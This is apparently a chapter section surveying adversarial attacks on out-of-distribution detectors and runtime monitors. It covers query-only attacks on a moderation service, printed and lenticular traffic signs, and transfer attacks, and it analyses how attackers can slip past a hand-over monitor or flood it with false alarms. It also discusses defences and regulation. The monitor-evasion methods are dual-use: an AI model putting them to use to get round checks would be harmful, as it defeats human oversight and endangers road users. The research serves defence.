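Most of the attacks described so far used the model's own gradients, which someone attacking a commercial service rarely has. They can instead send inputs and look at the outputs, or compute a perturbation on their own model and hope it also works on the target. If the system has a camera, they can also put something in front of it.

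### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker who sees a score S but not the network behind it can estimate the gradient by finite differences. They change the input x slightly in some direction v, then in the opposite direction, and compare the replies:

slope along v ≈ (S(x + h·v) − S(x − h·v)) / 2h.

A CIFAR-10-sized image has 3,072 values, so estimating a full gradient takes 6,144 queries, two per value. Changing the pixels in random groups takes fewer queries. With 100 groups, for example, each step takes 200 queries, so an attacker can take 15 steps with 3,000 queries.

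Sehwag and colleagues used a method of this kind on Clarifai's content moderation service, which sorts images into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs" and returns a confidence for each. They started with ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten images of Gaussian noise, all of which the service rated safe. They then got the service to put all 30 images in the other four categories, at a mean confidence of 0.7, using about 3,000 queries on average.

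Such an attack aims to overwhelm human moderators with harmless images. Similar false alarms can happen by accident. Software that the Metropolitan Police in London were testing to find nudity in photographs reportedly kept flagging pictures of deserts.

Sehwag and colleagues mention no OOD detector in the Clarifai service, and its five categories don't include "none of these". Their test therefore shows that an outsider can control a commercial classifier's confidence on OOD images, but not that a deployed detector fails. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have rejected at least 22% of the attacked images, because their mean confidence was 0.7, although an attacker who knew about the threshold could have used more queries to try to exceed it.

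Some detectors fail even when the attacker does no optimisation. The ATOM experiments of Chen and colleagues also put older detectors through the test with 75 corrupted versions of each OOD image. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the shares of OOD images missed were:

| Detector | Unmodified images | Worst of 75 versions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.5% | 100.0% |
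| ODIN | 21.7% | 99.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.0% | 91.9% |

An attacker can exploit this without the detector's score by submitting the 75 versions one at a time until the system accepts one. This works whenever submitting the worst version would, because the worst version passes exactly when at least one of the 75 does.

Repeated attempts explain part of this result. If a detector had a 5% chance of accepting each version, independently of the others, it would accept at least one of 75 versions 98% of the time. Versions of one image aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. The same arithmetic applies to unmodified images. A detector that catches 90% of OOD images has a 90% chance of accepting at least one of 22 independent ones, so an attacker who doesn't care which image gets through may not need to perturb any of them.

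### Printed traffic signs

The traffic-sign tests in *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) included a simple detector. The pipeline finds circles in a video frame, crops them and passes them to a classifier trained on 43 German traffic signs. It discards any image that the classifier labels with low confidence, much as the MSP baseline does. It rejects an unmodified company logo, which the classifier labels as a "bicycles crossing" sign with a confidence of 0.59. After the attack, the classifier labels the logo as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0, and the pipeline accepts it.

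A printed perturbation has to survive changes in distance, angle and light. The attack therefore averages its loss over randomly transformed copies of the image:

minimise c · average of F(τᵢ(x + M·δ)) + max(‖δ‖, L).

The loss F falls as the logit of the target sign rises above the others. Each τᵢ is a random change of perspective, brightness and size, and the mask M keeps the perturbation on the sign. The constant L removes any reward for shrinking the perturbation below L, because very small changes disappear in printing and filming.

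Sitawarin and colleagues point out that a system could ignore objects whose label keeps changing from frame to frame, as the labels of ordinary logos do when the camera moves. Averaging over transformations also defeats this safeguard, because the attacked logos mostly keep the target label.

The researchers tested a logo, which the attack changes only slightly, and a custom sign, which it makes by colouring in a shape or some text on a blank disc with whatever colours work best. They printed posters 30 inches across, fixed them to a pole and drove past at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windscreen. In frames where the pipeline detected the object, the classifier chose the target sign 95.24% of the time for the custom sign and 56.60% for the logo. The full paper, *DARTS* (2018), gives 96.51% and 52.50%.

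These rates come from two printed examples of each kind, at low speed. They also don't show how strong the detector is. In *DARTS*, the mean confidence was about 0.95 for the custom signs, while it is very close to 1 for real traffic signs. Both papers suggest a threshold close to 1, which might have rejected some of the attacked frames, but neither reports the share of frames that would pass a particular threshold.

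*DARTS* also tested a classifier adversarially trained on perturbed traffic signs. In digital tests, this training lowered the success rate of attacks starting from logos from 85.71% to 11.42%, and of those starting from real traffic signs from 54.34% to 2.53%. As in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sehwag and colleagues, training on perturbed ID images helped less against attacks that started from images outside the training distribution.

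Another attack in *DARTS* uses lenticular printing, the ridged plastic that shows different pictures from different angles, to show different signs to a driver and a camera at different heights. In an indoor test with three such signs, the classifier recognised whichever sign was visible from the camera's height, with a confidence of 1.0. An uncertainty score can't detect this attack, because the camera captures an ordinary traffic sign.

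*bAdvertisement* (2022) tests a commercial product, the Mobileye 630 PRO driver-assistance camera, rather than a research pipeline. The attack made the device read numbers in a printed lottery advertisement as speed limits. The winning numbers already looked much like speed-limit signs, and the researchers changed one of them to a limit that the device recognises. This is closer to forging a sign than to adding a small perturbation. Because the test covers the whole device, it can't distinguish a detector failure from a classifier failure.

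### Perturbations that transfer between models

A black-box attacker can avoid querying the model under attack by designing the attack on a substitute model. *DARTS* tested this by showing objects made for one traffic-sign classifier to a second one with a different architecture, trained on the same data. In digital tests, the second classifier gave the attacker's intended label to only 14.28% of the perturbed logos and 3.33% of the custom signs.

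The printed signs did much better than the digital ones. In the drive-by test videos, the second classifier chose the target in 97.71% of frames for a custom sign and 32.73% for a logo. These figures are for the best sign of each kind, while the digital figures are averages over many. An average is the right measure of how similar two models are, but an attacker needs only one sign that works and can test candidates on several models of their own before printing any. The two classifiers' shared training data probably helped, and an outsider might not have it.

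For in-distribution images, Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attacker computes the perturbation on an ensemble of substitute models that doesn't include the target. The attacker needs only the target model's predicted label for each image.

Transfer tests on detectors trained to resist attack mainly serve as a check for gradient masking. If a perturbation made on another model works better than a white-box attack, the white-box attack must have been poor. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked earlier detectors and tested their own detector, ATD, on the resulting images. They report that ATD stayed robust. *HALO* (2025) describes a newer detector and a more demanding check, in which HALO and ATD are each tested on images perturbed to fool the other, at a budget of 8/255. These transfer attacks, and others that use no gradients,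 were somewhat less effective against HALO than white-box PGD. This is the expected order and gives no sign of masking, but a better white-box attack might still exist.

### How little is known about deployed detectors

| Test | System | Attacker's access | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues, content moderation | Commercial service | Queries with confidence scores | None mentioned |
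| Sitawarin and colleagues, printed signs | Research pipeline | Full model | Confidence threshold |
| *DARTS*, second classifier | Research pipeline | Substitute model | Same pipeline, strictness of the threshold not tested |
| *bAdvertisement*, lottery advertisement | Commercial device | Physical object | Not tested separately |
| Chen and colleagues, 75 corruptions | Research models | Queries | Yes, several |

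The tests with a known detector used research models, and the tests on commercial products didn't isolate a detector, so none of them gives the miss rate of an OOD detector in a deployed product. Estimates for deployed systems therefore have to start from laboratory figures.

### A monitor that hands over control

A runtime monitor computes an uncertainty score for every input. If the score is below the threshold, the system acts on the classifier's answer. If it is above, the monitor passes the case to a person or starts a fallback, such as slowing a vehicle. Galil and El-Yaniv describe the usual way to set the threshold, in which the operator decides what share of inputs the model should answer by itself and sends the rest to an expert.

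Such a monitor can fail by accepting an OOD input with confidence. Suppose it rejects 90% of clean OOD inputs and 2% of attacked ones, as SNGP did on SVHN at the smallest budget that Zeng and colleagues tried. If a share a of the OOD inputs is attacked, the share missed is

0.10 · (1 − a) + 0.98 · a = 0.10 + 0.88a.

| Share of OOD inputs attacked | Missed per 1,000 OOD inputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
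| 5% | 144 |
| 20% | 276 |
| 50% | 540 |
| 100% | 980 |

If 5% of 1,000 OOD inputs are attacked, the monitor misses 95 of the 950 clean inputs and 49 of the 50 attacked ones. The attacked inputs then account for about a third of all misses.

The operator is unlikely to notice an attack on a small share of the OOD inputs. Suppose the system handles 100,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are OOD, and the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of the ID inputs. Without an attack, it raises 4,950 false alarms and 900 correct ones, or 5,850 in all. When attackers perturb 5% of the OOD inputs, the total drops to 5,806. That drop is smaller than the chance variation in the daily total, which is about 70 in either direction, and the monitor keeps no separate record of the inputs it misses.

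A monitor can also fail through false alarms. With the same figures, about 85% of alarms are false even without an attack, because OOD inputs are rare. If attackers also perturb 5% of the ID inputs and the monitor rejects them all, false alarms rise from 4,950 to about 9,650, and fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. People who review the alarms may start to dismiss them, or the operator may relax the threshold to reduce them. A relaxed threshold lets more OOD inputs through, so an attack that only causes false alarms can also lead to misses.

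False alarms have more direct consequences if the fallback is automatic. A vehicle monitor that checks six frames a second and wrongly rejects 5% of them raises a false alarm about every three seconds. Designers would have to require several alarms in a row before the vehicle stops. That rule makes sense for random errors, but it also lets a printed sign get past the monitor by keeping the score low in most frames, which the drive-by tests suggest is feasible.

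Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves an applicant only when its model predicts repayment with high confidence. Their attack, which changes the model's confidence but not its predictions, could make the lender approve people who will default.

### Who supplies the inputs

The value of a in the example depends on where the inputs come from. A camera on a factory line may photograph a new kind of part that is OOD, but nobody designed the part to fool the monitor. Unless someone tampers with the line, a is close to zero, and 90% is the right figure for the monitor.

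By contrast, ordinary users of a service that accepts uploads mostly send the kinds of images it was built for, so attackers may supply a large share of the OOD inputs. Attackers can also see which attempts succeed and repeat them. In this setting, a could be close to 1 even if attackers send only a tiny share of all traffic.

Roads are somewhere in between, and an average describes them badly. Few people put up perturbed signs, so a is tiny across all the objects that cars see. But one sign affects every car that passes it, and the attacker chooses the junction. For cars at that junction, the rejection rate under attack matters more than the average.

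If a monitor faces only natural shift, it is reasonable to judge it by its clean performance. Random noise changes a classifier's output far less than an optimised perturbation of the same size. The worst-of-75 test is also too pessimistic for such a monitor, because it counts only the most damaging of 75 versions of a scene, and natural variation isn't selected to fool the monitor. Robustness can also make clean detection worse. On CIFAR-10, the certified detector GOOD₁₀₀ was clearly worse than a normal network at detecting clean OOD images. An operator with no attackers would therefore miss more OOD inputs in exchange for protection they don't need.

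This argument assumes that the monitor is good at detecting natural shift, which may not be true.

### Detectors that answer a different question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most OOD detectors are misconceived, even leaving attacks aside. Logit-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

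Their simplest experiment uses a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks. Feature collapse gives dogs nearly the same features as cats, so the Mahalanobis detector separates dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

Logit-based detectors also do poorly at distinguishing ambiguous images from novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier's predictions for them should be uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models, logit-based detectors missed more than 60% of OOD images on average at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

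The same problem appeared in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 96.3% on its own data. When two other collections of sentence pairs served as OOD data, the uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of the inputs from one and more than 92% from the other. These inputs were unperturbed, so the result suggests that a language-model monitor could fail without an attack, but it doesn't show how attacks would affect one.

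Estimating the density of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct density model has mean 0, so it flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model with a mean far below 0 ranks higher values as more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is 0.921, the best possible. The wrong model detects OOD data better here because the best ranking depends on where the OOD data lie.

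The critique by Li and colleagues goes too far in places. To show that some errors are unavoidable, they train a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and treat its remaining error as a limit for every feature-based detector, but a nonlinear detector could in principle separate features that a linear one can't. They also argue that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful as training data accumulate, because the model grows certain about its weights. Their experiment supports this for a Bayesian last layer on fixed features, but the argument doesn't carry over to a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, whose variance stays high far from the training inputs however many there are.

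If the monitor in the earlier example misses 60% of clean OOD inputs rather than 10%, attacks on 5% of OOD inputs raise its overall miss rate only to 61.9%. Its operator should improve clean detection before worrying about a few attackers. If every OOD input is attacked, the monitor misses 98% whether its clean miss rate is 10% or 60%.

Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how common OOD inputs are and what they look like. An operator might estimate both from experience when the shift is natural, but an attacker deliberately changes both and looks for inputs to which the detector assigns a low probability of being OOD. A detector that estimates this probability would therefore still need testing under attack.

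### Possible responses

One option is to add a separate detector. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) tests one against two attackers who have the classifier's weights. One learns only whether the detector has flagged an input, while the other knows which features the detector uses and attacks them directly. The detector caught almost all successful label attacks at first and still caught 85% in the worst case. This is encouraging, but the result covers only label attacks on ID images. The detector also caught more than 90% of SVHN images in one setting, but these were unperturbed.

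Other detectors that are separate from the classifier have performed poorly under attack. Sehwag and colleagues attacked MagNet, which checks inputs before they reach the classifier, by adding its checks to the attacker's loss. On CIFAR-10, up to 97.3% of their perturbed OOD images were still classified as the target class.

A second detector is most useful if it fails on different inputs from the first. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched for the outliers that ten strong detectors were most likely to accept. All ten performed notably worse in more than one type of test, and some accepted images simply because of their colour. Combining two detectors with the same colour bias would therefore help little. A different kind of sensor may be a better second check, since lidar or radar readings could conflict with a sign in the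 camera image. *DARTS* raised this possibility but didn't test it.

Operators can also restrict what attackers send and see, for example by limiting queries and hiding confidence scores. If each account is limited to 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 3,000 queries would take a month from one account but a day from 30, and Sehwag and colleagues note that attackers can create many fake accounts. Hiding scores makes gradients harder to estimate, but it doesn't prevent transfer attacks or repeated attempts by someone who sees only whether an image was accepted. Restrictions work best where the operator can control the source of the inputs, which is possible in a factory but not on roads.

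Training on perturbed OOD images also helps. Sehwag and colleagues added an eleventh "background" class to a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it on only 5,000 OOD images, including perturbed versions. When the training images came from ImageNet, the share of perturbed ImageNet images that the classifier assigned to a randomly chosen target class fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on VOC12 images instead lowered the share to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over to a different dataset. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1 percentage point.

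Those figures probably understate the remaining risk, because the attack again aimed for a random class rather than the easiest one. Li and colleagues also found that an extra class helps mainly with inputs that resemble the examples used to train that class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the OOD class. It rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

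Outlier exposure has another drawback for monitors used under natural shift. In a test by Li and colleagues, it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. For a vehicle that has to recognise trucks in fog, this loss may outweigh the improvement in detecting new objects.

Certified detectors such as GOOD rule out every attack within a perturbation budget, but these budgets are small, and a custom sign with unrestricted colours falls far outside them.

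For any defence, a developer can report the rejection rates at the threshold in use for clean and attacked inputs, both ID and OOD. An operator can then put their own estimate of *a* into the formula above. An AUROC or a clean rejection rate alone isn't enough for this calculation.

### Safety standards and law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires technical measures to address adversarial examples "where appropriate". The Act doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a passing score. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested it. Providers could report a rejection rate under attack there, although the Act doesn't require this. The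 duties for high-risk systems are still being phased in.

The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so Galil and El-Yaniv's lender would be covered. Content moderation is not on the list. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-approval law, where UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system.

Industry standards for road vehicles treat unfamiliar inputs and attacks separately. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system encounters an object its designers didn't foresee, and excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity but doesn't prescribe specific technical solutions. A manufacturer could therefore test an OOD monitor on unfamiliar objects under the first standard and never test it on perturbed ones, unless its security engineers consider a roadside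 poster a possible attack.
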